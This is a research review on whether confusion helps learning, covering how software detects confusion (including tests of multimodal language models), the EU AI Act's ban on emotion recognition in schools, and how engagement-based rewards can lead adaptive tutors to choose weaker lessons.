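Only the first change the model predicts was more common than chance overall, and it exceeded chance in just six of the 12 datasets. The American results support the prediction that students become confused and then return to concentration, though the evidence for the return is weak. They don't support the prediction that confused students become frustrated and bored. Karumbaiah and colleagues can't explain why the results differ between the two countries. The countries' schools differ in many ways, and observers may also interpret the same expression differently.

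The re-analysis has weaknesses too. In most of the datasets, observers watched students in turn, and in one they returned to each student only every 200 seconds, so a student could become frustrated, recover and get bored between observations. By contrast, people in one of the original studies judged their own feelings every 20 seconds. Frustration was also rare, at no more than about 6% of observations in any dataset, so there were few shifts into or out of it to count.

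The corrected standard of 0.11 also assumes that all four states are equally common, but engaged concentration was far more common than the others in most of the datasets. Suppose students spend 70% of their time in engaged concentration and 10% in each of the other states, and that their state at each moment is random. Once repeats are removed, L averages about 0.18 for the change from concentration to confusion and about −0.09 for the change from confusion to frustration. Judged against 0.11, the first change would seem more common than chance and the second less common, even though the states are random.

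So the findings about individual changes are uncertain, including the one that supports the model. The broader criticism is better supported. The original studies used the wrong standard, and students in many other settings do not clearly follow the predicted path. A program that treats every confused student as about to get frustrated and give up would be relying on a sequence that researchers have not reliably found.

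### Conditions that might decide the outcome

Duration is the most common explanation for the mixed results. *Sequences of Frustration and Confusion, and Learning* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2013) found that brief episodes of confusion and frustration were associated with better learning, and long ones with worse learning. The pattern was so similar for the two states that combining them predicted learning better than treating them separately.

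In the decimals experiment, too, pupils with longer episodes of confusion or frustration scored lower. But, as with the faulty devices, this may be because pupils who already knew more resolved their confusion faster. The researchers also estimated each pupil's state only once per problem, so they couldn't distinguish a pupil who was confused for twenty seconds and then worked out the answer from one who was confused for the whole problem. Richey and colleagues propose that a program could offer a hint once confusion has lasted more than a couple of minutes. This is worth testing, but their data don't establish that two minutes is the right limit.

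Prior knowledge probably matters too, since a student needs something to reason with. In *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (2007), Große and Renkl compared a mix of correct and incorrect solutions with correct solutions only. Students who knew a lot about the topic did better on far transfer problems after the mix, but students who knew little did worse. Similarly, in Lehman and colleagues' experiment, able and driven students did best on some of the problems after false feedback.

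Guidance may make up for a lack of prior knowledge. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012), in *The effectiveness of using incorrect examples to support learning about decimal magnitude*, gave students more guidance as they compared correct and incorrect solutions, and how much the students benefited did not depend on their prior knowledge. The two experiments differ in other ways, so guidance may not be the reason. But the result fits what tutors already do when they tell a weaker student which line contains the mistake and let a stronger student find it alone.

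Help can work without giving confused learners the answer. In Lehman's later experiments, the help that worked left learners time to think, and a quick explanation might have let them skip that thinking. A student who lacks a basic fact still needs to be told it.

Confidence and interest could matter even when two students know the same amount. Ocumpaugh and colleagues include both in their SDVET model (skills, difficulty, value, efficacy and time), where efficacy means a person's belief that she can do a task. As Zambrano and colleagues explain the model, it predicts that a student whose skills exceed the difficulty of a task will get bored. If the task is somewhat too hard, she will keep going and may even enjoy the struggle, provided she cares about it and thinks she can manage. If she doesn't care, or expects to fail, the same task may become intolerable and then boring.

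Two students might each get the same physics problem wrong four times. One wants to be an engineer and has solved harder problems before, so she draws a new diagram. The other has decided he is no good at physics and looks out of the window. A program given only their wrong answers would treat them alike.

The model also predicts that confidence and interest protect students only for a while, because sustained effort tires them. This complicates any rule based on how long a student has struggled. In studies of an educational game, students with higher self-efficacy tended to have longer spells of frustration that eventually turned into concentration or delight. Their long struggles were partly a sign of persistence, and a program that intervened after two minutes might have kept them from finding the solution themselves.

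Most of the evidence on confidence and interest is correlational, and both depend on past success. Students who have usually done well in science, for example, tend to feel able to do it. An experimenter could test the role of value more directly by explaining to a random half of the students why a topic matters, giving everyone the same confusing task, and comparing the two groups on a later test.

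### What students do while they are confused

If confusion helps by making students think, what they do while confused should predict learning better than how often they are confused. Sabourin and Lester tested this in Crystal Island, a game about investigating a mysterious illness. Students who kept working on the science after they became confused learned more than those who wandered off to explore, and were more likely to report concentrating later.

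Zambrano and colleagues studied the same game in more detail, with 122 middle-school pupils who played it for about an hour over two days. Players read articles, question characters, test objects in a laboratory and record their findings on a worksheet. Detectors used the game's logs to estimate each pupil's affect in every 20-second interval, and the researchers counted what pupils did in the intervals labelled as confused.

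The table shows how each behaviour during confusion correlated with learning gains. The correlations are Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and tends to be smaller than an ordinary correlation for a relationship of the same strength. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if there were no real relationship.

| Behaviour while confused | Correlation with learning gain | p-value |
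|---|---|---|
| Adding to the worksheet | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Rushing through articles or conversations | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Testing several times in quick succession | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Long conversations with characters | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Testing after plenty of reading or conversation | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Staying outdoors without doing anything | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Staying in a building without doing anything | −0.18 | 0.10 |

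Pupils who used the worksheet more while confused gained more. Organising what they knew may have helped them, but pupils who were more interested in science at the start also used the worksheet more when confused, so their interest could account for some of the gain.

The result for rushing is more surprising. The researchers counted a pupil as rushing if, for example, she spent less than ten seconds on an article, which usually suggests that someone isn't reading. In this game, rushing was most common when pupils were bored. Zambrano and colleagues think confused pupils were skimming for a particular piece of information. A pupil who has forgotten whether a disease spreads through food might reopen the article, find the line and close it within eight seconds. If so, the same log entry would mean different things depending on what the pupil was trying to do.

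However, pupils rarely rushed while confused. They did so an average of 0.006 times per 20-second interval, or about once in 55 minutes of confusion, and the game lasted only about an hour. Most pupils therefore probably never did it, so the correlation depends heavily on the few who did.

The researchers calculated 175 correlations between seven behaviours and five measures of motivation and knowledge, for the whole game and for each of four affective states. Nineteen had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone usually produced between 4 and 15 such results in a simulation, so some of the relationships are probably real. But none of the correlations survived correction for the number of tests, so the data don't show which relationships those are.

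It is too early to design a program around any of them, but an experiment could test the most promising one. Among pupils who seem confused, the game could suggest the worksheet to some, chosen at random, and leave the rest alone. Researchers could then compare how well the two groups understand the topic, to learn whether the worksheet helps confused pupils rather than whether keen pupils like to use it.

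Replication matters because studies of frustration in this one game have conflicted. Sabourin and Lester found that frustrated students seemed to learn more if they took a break and explored the island. In the newer study, pupils who spent more of their frustrated time idle outdoors learned less, while those who paused inside a building may have learned slightly more. Zambrano and colleagues suggest that some pauses are for thinking, and that leaving the places where students do the science is a sign of giving up. Pausing indoors may help for that reason, but the difference could also be due to chance.

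### More than one kind of confusion

Some researchers think the results conflict because "confusion" and "frustration" each cover several states. James Paul Gee, who studies learning in video games, described a pleasant frustration that players feel when a challenge is hard but seems within reach. This feeling may be closer to brief confusion over a good puzzle than to the frustration of someone who sees no point in the task. In *The Confrustion Constellation*, Ryan Baker and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed treating confusion and frustration as a group of related states instead of two separate ones.

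*Exploring Confusion and Frustration as Non-linear Dynamical Systems*, by Cloude, Munshi and colleagues, describes two kinds of frustration distinguished in older research on animal learning. Primary frustration occurs when a reward is later or smaller than expected, and it can make a learner try harder. Conditioned frustration occurs when repeated failure has taught a learner to expect more failure, and it is thought to discourage effort. A student who gets her first wrong answer after ten right ones might feel primary frustration, while one who has failed every test this year might feel conditioned frustration.

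Cloude and colleagues looked for subtypes in data from 74 sixth-graders who used Betty's Brain, a program in which pupils learn about climate change by teaching it to a virtual character. One set of detectors identified confusion and frustration from the pupils' actions, and separate software labelled their facial expressions. The software labelled confused pupils as surprised 37% of the time and disgusted 30% of the time, and the figures for frustrated pupils were similar.

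Pupils whose faces showed sadness in a more regular pattern while they were confused tended to learn more (a correlation of 0.27), and those who showed disgust in a more regular pattern while frustrated tended to learn less (−0.33). Neither correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests, and only 41 pupils had enough data for the frustration analysis. This evidence is too weak to support Cloude and colleagues' suggestion that productive confusion may involve some sadness.

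Like the zone of optimal confusion, subtypes of confusion can be used to explain any result after the fact. Researchers could test them by classifying each episode in advance, then giving help at random in some episodes of each kind. If the subtypes are real and useful, the same hint should help more in one kind of confusion than in another.

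## Can software detect confusion and respond to it well?

A program has to detect that a student is confused before it can help her at the right moment. Several studies that linked confusion to good or bad results also relied on detectors, so the strength of their evidence depends partly on how accurate those detectors were.

### What confusion looks like

Darwin noticed that people frown when an obstacle interrupts their train of thought. Research on AutoTutor, the conversational tutoring program, supports his observation. D'Mello and Graesser report that a lowered brow with tightened eyelids accompanied confusion in two studies, one in which seven learners said aloud what they were feeling and one in which trained judges rated recordings of 28 learners. A pull at the corners of the lips accompanied confusion only in the first study.

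Other signs come from the body. In a chair with pressure sensors, confused students leaned less on the backrest, which suggests they sat up. Their small movements also became more irregular. In a study of 27 learners, an algorithm used heart activity, brow-muscle activity and skin conductance to distinguish confusion from other states with moderate accuracy.

Students rarely say that they are confused, but their wording can reveal it. Confused students working with AutoTutor used fewer connecting words such as "because" and more words like "block" and "stop". They also answered slowly and briefly, often after a vague hint or negative feedback.

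None of these signs is unique to confusion, since a tired student may also answer slowly and briefly. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on facial expressions and concluded that people in the same emotional state often make different faces, and that one expression can accompany several states. Their review was mainly about emotions such as anger and fear, but the problem applies to confusion too. A student may frown because she is concentrating or because the sun is on her screen.

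### How researchers build a detector

Researchers first decide whose judgment of the learner's emotions to treat as correct. In the AutoTutor study, the learner, an untrained peer and two trained judges each watched the recordings and labelled the learner's emotions at about 100 moments. The learner knows most about how she felt, but she may misremember it or not want to admit it. The peer and judges see only her outward behaviour.

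The researchers then turn the recordings into numbers, such as how far the brow is lowered or how many hints the student has requested. They train an algorithm to find which combinations of these numbers distinguish the moments labelled as confused from the rest. Finally, they test the detector on students whose data it was not trained on. Otherwise, a detector might seem accurate only because it had learned that one student in the training data frowned a lot and was often confused.

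*Emotional Learning Analytics* describes emotion detectors for a physics game that 137 middle and high school students played in class. Observers noted the students' emotions during play, and software measured 19 facial movements, head position and body motion from video. The face-based detectors were moderately accurate and generalised across days, class periods, genders and ethnic groups, but they worked only when the software could find a face, which it often can't do if a student turns away or the room is dark. Detectors based on the game's logs were less accurate but nearly always available. Combining the two types covered 98% of cases and lowered accuracy by less than 5% compared with the face-based detectors alone.

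A detector that works on new students from the same schools may still fail elsewhere. In 2014, Ocumpaugh and colleagues tested detectors for ASSISTments, the online maths program, on students from urban, suburban and rural areas. Detectors trained on students from one kind of area generalised poorly to students from another.

### Two measures of accuracy

Raw agreement can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose two observers label the same 100 moments.

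| | Observer B: confused | Observer B: not confused |
|---|---|---|
| Observer A: confused | 10 | 10 |
| Observer A: not confused | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 moments, which sounds good. But each of them labelled 20% of the moments as confused, so they would have agreed on 68% by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

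Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers use kappa to measure how well two people agree, or how well a detector agrees with a person.

Many detectors give each moment a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often evaluate these detectors by their AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen confused moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unconfused one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average. Suppose two confused moments score 0.8 and 0.4, and three unconfused ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The confused moment has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

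A good AUC doesn't guarantee that a program will interrupt the right students. If the program in this example stepped in whenever a student's score passed 0.5, it would interrupt two students, one of whom was not confused, and miss another student who was confused.

### How accurate are detectors now?

Much of the research on video uses DAiSEE, a public collection of 9,068 ten-second clips of people learning online. *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025) reports that ten annotators voted on the level of boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration in each clip. Recent models trained to choose among DAiSEE's four levels of engagement are right only 55–65% of the time, according to *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026).

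Some of the errors may be in the labels. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfusionBench*, point out that some DAiSEE clips labelled as confused show little sign of confusion, while some labelled as unconfused do show it. To make a cleaner test, they cut clips into two-second pieces and used two AI models to find pieces that might show confusion. Two researchers kept the 301 pieces that both thought plausible, and two experts on facial expression and cognition reviewed them. Even after this selection, the experts confirmed confusion in only 224 pieces, about three quarters of the total. They rejected 31 and were unsure about 46.

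Dong and colleagues then tested two multimodal language models, which can interpret video as well as text, without training them for the task. They ran one test on the 224 confirmed clips and 226 clips without confusion, and another on ten five-minute videos. The table converts their published results into kappa and AUC, scoring each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and counting ties as half.

| Model | Test | Kappa | AUC |
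|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Short clips | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Short clips | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Five-minute videos | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Five-minute videos | 0.16 | 0.58 |

The results on short clips probably overstate how well Gemini detects confusion. The confirmed examples of confusion included only clips that Gemini had already flagged, so the test can't reveal kinds of confusion that Gemini usually misses. The researchers also left out clips the experts were unsure about, and most of the unconfused clips showed none of the usual signs of confusion.

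In the long videos, Gemini reported 201 episodes of confusion where there were 101. This comparison overstates Gemini's error, because it sometimes split one long episode into many. In one video, the person was labelled as confused throughout, and Gemini reported 22 episodes. Counting two-second segments instead avoids this problem. Gemini flagged 66% of the confused segments and 28% of the unconfused ones.

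That second figure would matter a great deal in a classroom. More than half of the segments in these videos showed confusion, which is unlikely in most lessons. Suppose a student is confused in 10% of the roughly 1,000 segments in a 33-minute lesson. At the same error rates, Gemini would correctly flag about 66 of those 100 segments and wrongly flag about 250 of the other 900, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

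Both models are small and fast, so larger ones may do better. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* notes that rewording the instructions can also shift accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points in this kind of task. But even a much better model could not resolve the cases that experts find unclear.

Written messages can give a clearer signal. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 16,851 exchanges between undergraduates and a chatbot that helped them with programming assignments. A message counted as confused if the student repeated the question, rephrased the same confusion or repeated an error. On a sample of 150 exchanges, the model's labels for confusion agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators (kappas of 0.92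 and 0.95).

These figures are much higher than those for video, but the task was also easier. The model and the annotators labelled what the student had written, not how she felt. A student who was lost and stopped typing would not count, and neither would one who was confused in her first message. The model labelled 11% of messages as confused, far more than the one explicit statement in 1,167 responses to AutoTutor, partly because repeating a question was enough to count. The students were also asking the chatbot for help, whereas AutoTutor mostly asked the questions.

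### Detecting confusion doesn't reveal how it will end

Even a perfect detector of confusion would not measure learning. Suppose it finds that two students are confused at 10:15, and by 10:20 one has worked out the problem and the other has given up. Their records at 10:15 would be identical, although only one of them was about to learn something. The detector would also find no confusion in a student who misunderstood the lesson without noticing.

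*Moments of Confusion in Simulation-Based Learning Environments* (2020) studied undergraduates who predicted the result of a simulation, observed it and then explained it. Students struggled most when their confidence didn't match whether they were right. This mismatch affected the signs of confusion in the software's logs more than it affected what students learned.

To decide whether to step in, a program needs to predict whether a student will resolve her confusion without help, which has been studied much less. D'Mello and Graesser's curves of rising and falling confusion came from ratings that people made afterwards, but a program would have to make its prediction while the student was still working.

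Sharmin and colleagues come closer by looking at what students wrote after the chatbot replied to a confused message. In 26% of 1,718 cases, the student's next message showed confusion again. In 12%, the student expressed understanding or moved to a new topic without further signs of confusion, which the researchers call observed understanding. The remaining 62% showed neither confusion nor observed understanding. A student who moved on may have understood or may have given up. The analysis also had to exclude 194 confused messages that ended a conversation, and students who leave may be the ones who most need help.

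Sharmin and colleagues also describe work by Scarlatos and others on predicting whether a tutor's reply will lead the student to answer correctly on the next turn. Predicting this is more useful than predicting confusion, but a correct answer right after help is still a measure of performance rather than learning.

It is hard to predict from ordinary records which confused students would recover alone, because tutors have usually already helped them. Researchers could withhold help for a few minutes in randomly chosen episodes of confusion, record which students recovered, and test them later on the same idea. A detector trained on those results would estimate which confused students need help.

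### Do tutors that respond to emotion teach better?

Affective AutoTutor is a version of AutoTutor that detects boredom, confusion and frustration and adjusts its animated tutor's words, facial expression and voice in response. As Lehman describes it, the tutor might tell a confused student that the material can be confusing and add, "Just keep going and I'm sure you'll get it." Its replies place the blame on the material or the tutor rather than the student.

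Researchers randomly assigned students to the affective version or the ordinary one for two 30-minute sessions. Students with little prior knowledge learned more from the affective version, but only in the second session. *Emotional Learning Analytics* reports that the affective version also led to better scores on a transfer test. Lehman notes that only some students learned more with it, and that the advantage was greatest for those who knew little.

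This supports responding to emotion, at least for beginners, but it doesn't show that detecting confusion was necessary. The program also responded to boredom and frustration, and students might have benefited just as much from encouragement at random moments. A fairer test of the detector would give both groups the same kind of response but base it on the student's emotional state in only one group.

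Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011) randomly assigned 72 students to one of three versions of ITSPOKE, a physics tutor that students talk to. The first version used students' speech to detect when they gave a correct answer but sounded uncertain. It then gave extra teaching, such as follow-up questions or a fuller explanation, because someone who is right but unsure may have guessed. The second gave the extra teaching at random points, and the third didn't respond to uncertainty. According to *Emotional Learning Analytics*, students with the first version learned slightly more than those with the second, but the difference was not statistically significant.

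With about 24 students per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers found that learning was related to how many adaptive responses a student received. But students received a response only after a correct answer, so those who received many may simply have answered more questions correctly.

In one version of Crystal Island, the game about a mysterious illness, characters responded in text to players' emotions. They either mirrored the player's emotion, for example by expressing frustration to a frustrated player, or expressed a different one meant to help, such as empathy. Lehman reports that these responses influenced how players moved between emotional states but did not work well for some states, particularly confusion.

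One explanation is that sympathy doesn't tell a confused student what she has misunderstood. In a survey by Lehman, learners said they preferred more information and feedback when confused, and different help when bored or frustrated. Expert human tutors most often responded to confusion with direct instruction. Neither finding shows that instruction works best, since students may prefer an answer that saves them from thinking.

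Sharmin and colleagues compared three features of the chatbot's replies to confused messages: whether they included an example, analogy or comparison; whether they offered encouragement or acknowledged difficulty; and how long they were.

| Chatbot's reply | Student then showed observed understanding | Student was confused again |
|---|---|---|
| With an example, analogy or comparison | 21% | 16% |
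| Without one | 11% | 26% |
| With encouragement or acknowledgement of difficulty | 10% | 31% |
| Without it | 12% | 25% |
| Shortest quarter of replies | 16% | 21% |
| Longest quarter of replies | 6% | 30% |

The differences for encouragement could easily be due to chance. Examples were associated with more understanding even after the researchers controlled for length and encouragement, but only 90 replies contained an example, and students showed understanding after 19 of those. Longer replies were associated with worse results, perhaps because the useful part was harder to find. The average reply was 442 words, a lot for a confused student to read. But harder questions probably led to longer answers, and students who asked them would have been more likely to stay confused anyway.

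Researchers could settle this by randomly varying the length of replies and whether they contain an example, then testing students later without the chatbot. For now, it makes sense for a tutor to try a brief example. There is little reason to expect encouragement alone to resolve a misunderstanding, though it may persuade a student to keep working, an effect that might not be visible in her next message.

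### The European ban

In the European Union, schools can't legally use many of these detectors. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cite concerns in the Act that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, that the systems are unreliable, and that students are in a vulnerable position.

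Better detectors would address only some of these concerns. Kupiec argues in *Teaching without emotions* that the main reason for the ban is the imbalance of power between institutions and students. On this view, a school should not monitor its students' feelings even if it could do so accurately.

The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that, under the guidelines, the ban does not cover inferences from written text. However, according to the law firm Freshfields, typing patterns count as biometric data.

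| What a school's detector uses to infer emotion | Is it banned? |
|---|---|
| Face, voice or heart activity | Yes |
| Typing rhythm | Yes |
| The content of written messages | No |
| Wrong answers and hint requests | Probably not |
| Response times | Less clear |

Wrong answers and hint requests probably fall outside the ban because they describe what a student did on a task rather than her body or how she moves. Response times are a less clear case because they are more like typing rhythm. A detector like the one in ASSISTments, which uses all three, might be legal, but a school would need advice on how it processes the timing data. A tutor like ITSPOKE, which detects uncertainty from students' voices, would be much harder to defend.

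It would be risky for a company to argue that confusion isn't an emotion, even though some psychologists believe this. The Act's list of emotions, which includes surprise and amusement, is not exhaustive, and the guidelines call for a broad reading that also covers attitudes. Fatigue and pain don't count because they are physical states.

The ban's medical and safety exceptions are narrow. A system for medical treatment may qualify, but the Future of Privacy Forum explains that general well-being monitoring, such as stress detection, does not. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not property. "Educational institutions" covers every level from nursery to university, and the Dutch data protection authority includes distance learning. The law firm CMS lists an online language course among the examples outside the ban. The difference may be whether an institution has authority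 over the learner, as when a school requires a pupil to use a language app rather than an adult choosing it for herself. Kupiec treats this authority as the deciding criterion.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines two days later. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

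In July 2026, the EU amended the Act but left this ban in place. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Those duties will apply to emotion recognition systems that qualify for an exception. The ban doesn't cover detectors that use only text or logs, but data protection law does, and it requires personal data to be accurate enough for its purpose. A school that records a pupil as confused may therefore have to justify that label, which is difficult when even experts looking at the same clip can't always decide whether a pupil is confused.

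## What happens when an adaptive system is rewarded for engagement?

Once software can estimate whether a student is absorbed, bored or confused, its developers can include that estimate in the reward. Several research groups have built tutoring systems whose reward includes engagement, emotion or confidence. Some of these systems made students feel better, but we can't tell from most of the studies whether that part of the reward helped or harmed learning.

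### How a tutor learns from rewards

In reinforcement learning, software improves its choices by trial and error. At each step, a tutoring program has a description of the student's situation, called the state, which might include her last few answers and how long they took. The program picks an action, such as giving a hint. It then receives a reward, and the student's response leads to a new state. The program's policy assigns an action to each state.

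Most algorithms look for the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps from now counts about 35% as much as an immediate one, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35.

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Optimize the Policies of an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Georgila, Core and colleagues, 2019) used this value of γ in a program that teaches future US Army officers to counsel their subordinates. The learner chooses from a menu what to say to an animated soldier, and after each choice a coach can comment on it, give a hint about the next one, or stay silent. The state included the number of correct choices so far, response times and the difficulty of the question.

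The researchers first had the coach act at random with 93 undergraduates, so that the records would contain every kind of action. An algorithm then estimated how much reward tended to follow each action in each situation. If hints after a slow, wrong answer led to an average total reward of 14, and silence led to 12, the policy would be to give a hint.

Georgila and colleagues note that rewards can include delayed results such as test scores. If the rewards leave out these results, an algorithm may choose help that gets students through practice but leaves them unable to succeed alone.

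### A reward that picks the weaker lesson

Suppose an adaptive system has two ten-minute lessons on falling objects. Lesson A explains the principle at once. Lesson B shows an elephant and a pebble landing together, leaves the student puzzled for four minutes, and then helps her work out why. The developers give the system a reward of +1 for each minute the student is engaged and −1 for each minute she is confused. All the numbers are invented.

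| | Lesson A | Lesson B |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged minutes | 10 | 6 |
| Confused minutes | 0 | 4 |
| Rise in test score | 5 points | 12 points |
| Reward | 10 | 2 |

The system would learn to give lesson A, although students learn less than half as much from it. A perfect detector of confusion would not prevent this. Removing the penalty for confusion would not prevent it either, since A would still score 10 to the other lesson's 6. If confused minutes counted as engaged, the two lessons would tie.

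The developers could add the test to the reward. If each point of test gain is worth w, lesson A earns 10 + 5w and lesson B earns 2 + 12w. B wins when

2 + 12w > 10 + 5w

which means that 7w must exceed 8, so w must exceed 8/7, or about 1.14. A weight of 1 might look generous to the test, but A would still win by 15 to 14.

Discounting makes it harder for B to win. If γ is 0.9 per minute and the test comes straight after the lesson, B's confused minutes come early and count nearly in full, while the test result counts for only 35%. The weight on the test then has to exceed about 2.8 for B to win. A test a month later would count for almost nothing unless the developers exempted it from discounting.

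A reward for each engaged minute also favours slow teaching. If lesson A took 20 minutes to teach the same material, it would score 20. Rewarding speed carries the opposite risk. Georgila and colleagues describe an arithmetic tutor that was rewarded for reducing the time students spent on each problem. Students solved problems faster, but the tutor's developers didn't test whether the students also learned less.

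### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, while discussing British monetary policy, that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments rely on them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Engagement may be a reasonable sign of learning when nobody is trying to raise it, but it may be a much worse one once an algorithm is searching for whatever raises it most.

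Part of the problem arises from selection alone. Suppose developers compare many policies, and that average engagement and average learning are jointly normal across them. This means that both follow bell curves and that they are related by a straight line with scatter around it. Let r be the correlation between them. If the developers choose a policy that is z SD above average in engagement, then

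expected learning = r × z

in SDs above the average policy. The most engaging of 100 policies will typically be about 2.5 SD above average in engagement. If r is 0.3, its expected learning is only 0.75 SD above average, and there is roughly a one in five chance that it teaches less than the average policy. Choosing on learning directly would give 2.5 SD. If r is −0.3, the chosen policy will on average be 0.75 SD worse than one picked at random, and a wider search will make matters worse.

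These SDs measure differences between policies, not between students, and they may be small. If one SD is two marks out of 100 on the final test, 0.75 SD is only 1.5 marks.

To estimate r, developers would have to assign students at random to many teaching policies, then compare the average engagement and later test scores under each. They can't use the correlation of about 0.3 between students' engagement and their results, because it compares students rather than policies. The two comparisons can disagree, as they did for confusion in the decimals experiment.

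Even a sound estimate of r may not hold for long under strong optimisation. Policies written by teachers might differ mainly in how clearly they explain things, and clear explanations could raise both engagement and learning. An algorithm that searches more widely will also find prizes, easier problems and cliffhangers. These may raise engagement a great deal without teaching anything, so they will be common among the most engaging policies, and r will be lower among those policies than among the teachers' policies.

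The algorithm may also raise measured engagement without making learners more engaged. If a detector counts frequent clicks as a sign of engagement, the algorithm will receive a high reward for assigning tasks that require many clicks, even if they are dull.

### Easier games and longer play

Randomised experiments with an educational game show how engagement and learning can diverge. *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (Lomas, Patel and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments with Battleship Numberline, in which players hit a target by estimating numbers on a number line. The game was on a website popular with teachers, and players could stop whenever they liked. The first experiment, with 10,478 sessions, varied how far off an estimate could be and still hit.

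| Allowed error | Attempts that hit | Average number of attempts | Average time played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of the line | 29% | 12.6 | 61 seconds |
| 5% | 43% | 14.6 | 67 seconds |
| 10% | 63% | 17.0 | 72 seconds |

Lomas and colleagues had expected players to prefer moderate difficulty, as many theories of game design predict. They thought the game might not have been easy enough to bore anyone, so they ran a second experiment, with 69,642 sessions, that included targets covering up to 40% of the line. Players did not stop sooner even when the targets were this large.

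Among 1,392 players who had made more than 30 attempts at placing decimals, those with large targets improved more slowly than those with small ones. An algorithm rewarded for time played would therefore have chosen large targets, the design with the slowest learning.

This is good evidence that difficulty affects how long people play, but weaker evidence about learning. The study measured learning as improvement during the game, with no later test, and only among players who kept going. Players who persist with small targets may be unusually determined.

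Players also stayed longer with a set of 45 different fractions than with a set of six, though the two sets were about equally hard. An algorithm rewarded for play would probably choose both more variety and larger targets. Only the larger targets would give a teacher reason to worry, because they make the game easier.

In *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem* (2016), Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues later let algorithms choose a game's design. They concluded that people must stay involved to ensure the algorithm optimises the right measure.

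### Trade-offs in a working tutor

A much larger study shows how much a tutor can lose by optimizing for a quick measure. For *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) worked with the CK-12 Foundation, a non-profit that runs free online science courses. When a student gets a question wrong, the system shows one piece of help, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or some definitions, and the student tries again.

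The researchers treated the choice of help as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this simple form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm estimates the average reward of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate, without planning a sequence of actions.

The system's designers wanted to promote both knowledge and engagement, so Schmucker and colleagues compared several measures from the logs. One was whether the student got the question right on her second attempt. Another was an estimate of her ability at the end of the session, based on her first attempts at all the questions.

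On one biology question about proteins in cell membranes, 77% of second attempts were correct after students saw a paragraph from the lesson, compared with 69% after a hint that "mono-" means single. But students who saw the hint had a higher average ability estimate at the end of the session. With only one question, that difference could be due to chance, so the researchers also compared policies across 178 biology questions for which the choice of help detectably affected ability.

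| What the policy maximised | Correct on second attempt | Ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random help) | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| Second-attempt success | 67.2% | 0.250 |
| Ability | 60.6% | 0.332 |
| 0.4 × second-attempt success + 0.6 × ability | 63.7% | 0.332 |

Aiming at the proxy, second-attempt success, achieved a little over half of the possible improvement in ability, as we would expect from the selection formula when r is positive but well below 1. The combined reward improved ability as much as aiming at ability alone and got more students through the current question, which the researchers hoped would keep them engaged.

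The ability figures are uncertain by about 0.11 either way. The researchers also picked these questions because the choice of help mattered for ability, so the trade-off is probably smaller for most others. The policies performed almost identically across all 1,336 biology questions analysed, partly because the algorithm used second-attempt success wherever it had too little data on the intended measure.

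The shortage of data helps explain why developers use quick measures. Even with hundreds of students for each piece of help, the choice of help had a detectable effect on second-attempt success for about 70% of questions, but on ability for only 11%. A student's performance over a whole session depends on much besides one hint. A test a month later would depend on even more, so an algorithm would need still more students to learn from it.

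### Tutors rewarded for confidence, emotion or persistence

In the counselling program, Georgila and colleagues gave the coach a reward at the end of each practice conversation:

reward = test gain + score in the previous conversation + score in the current one + gain in confidence

The four parts of the reward had equal weights but different ranges. The test gain could range from −1 to 1, the gain in confidence from −7 to 7, and each conversation score from 0 to 20. One more correct choice in a conversation therefore added as much to the reward as a rise of 100 percentage points in the test gain.

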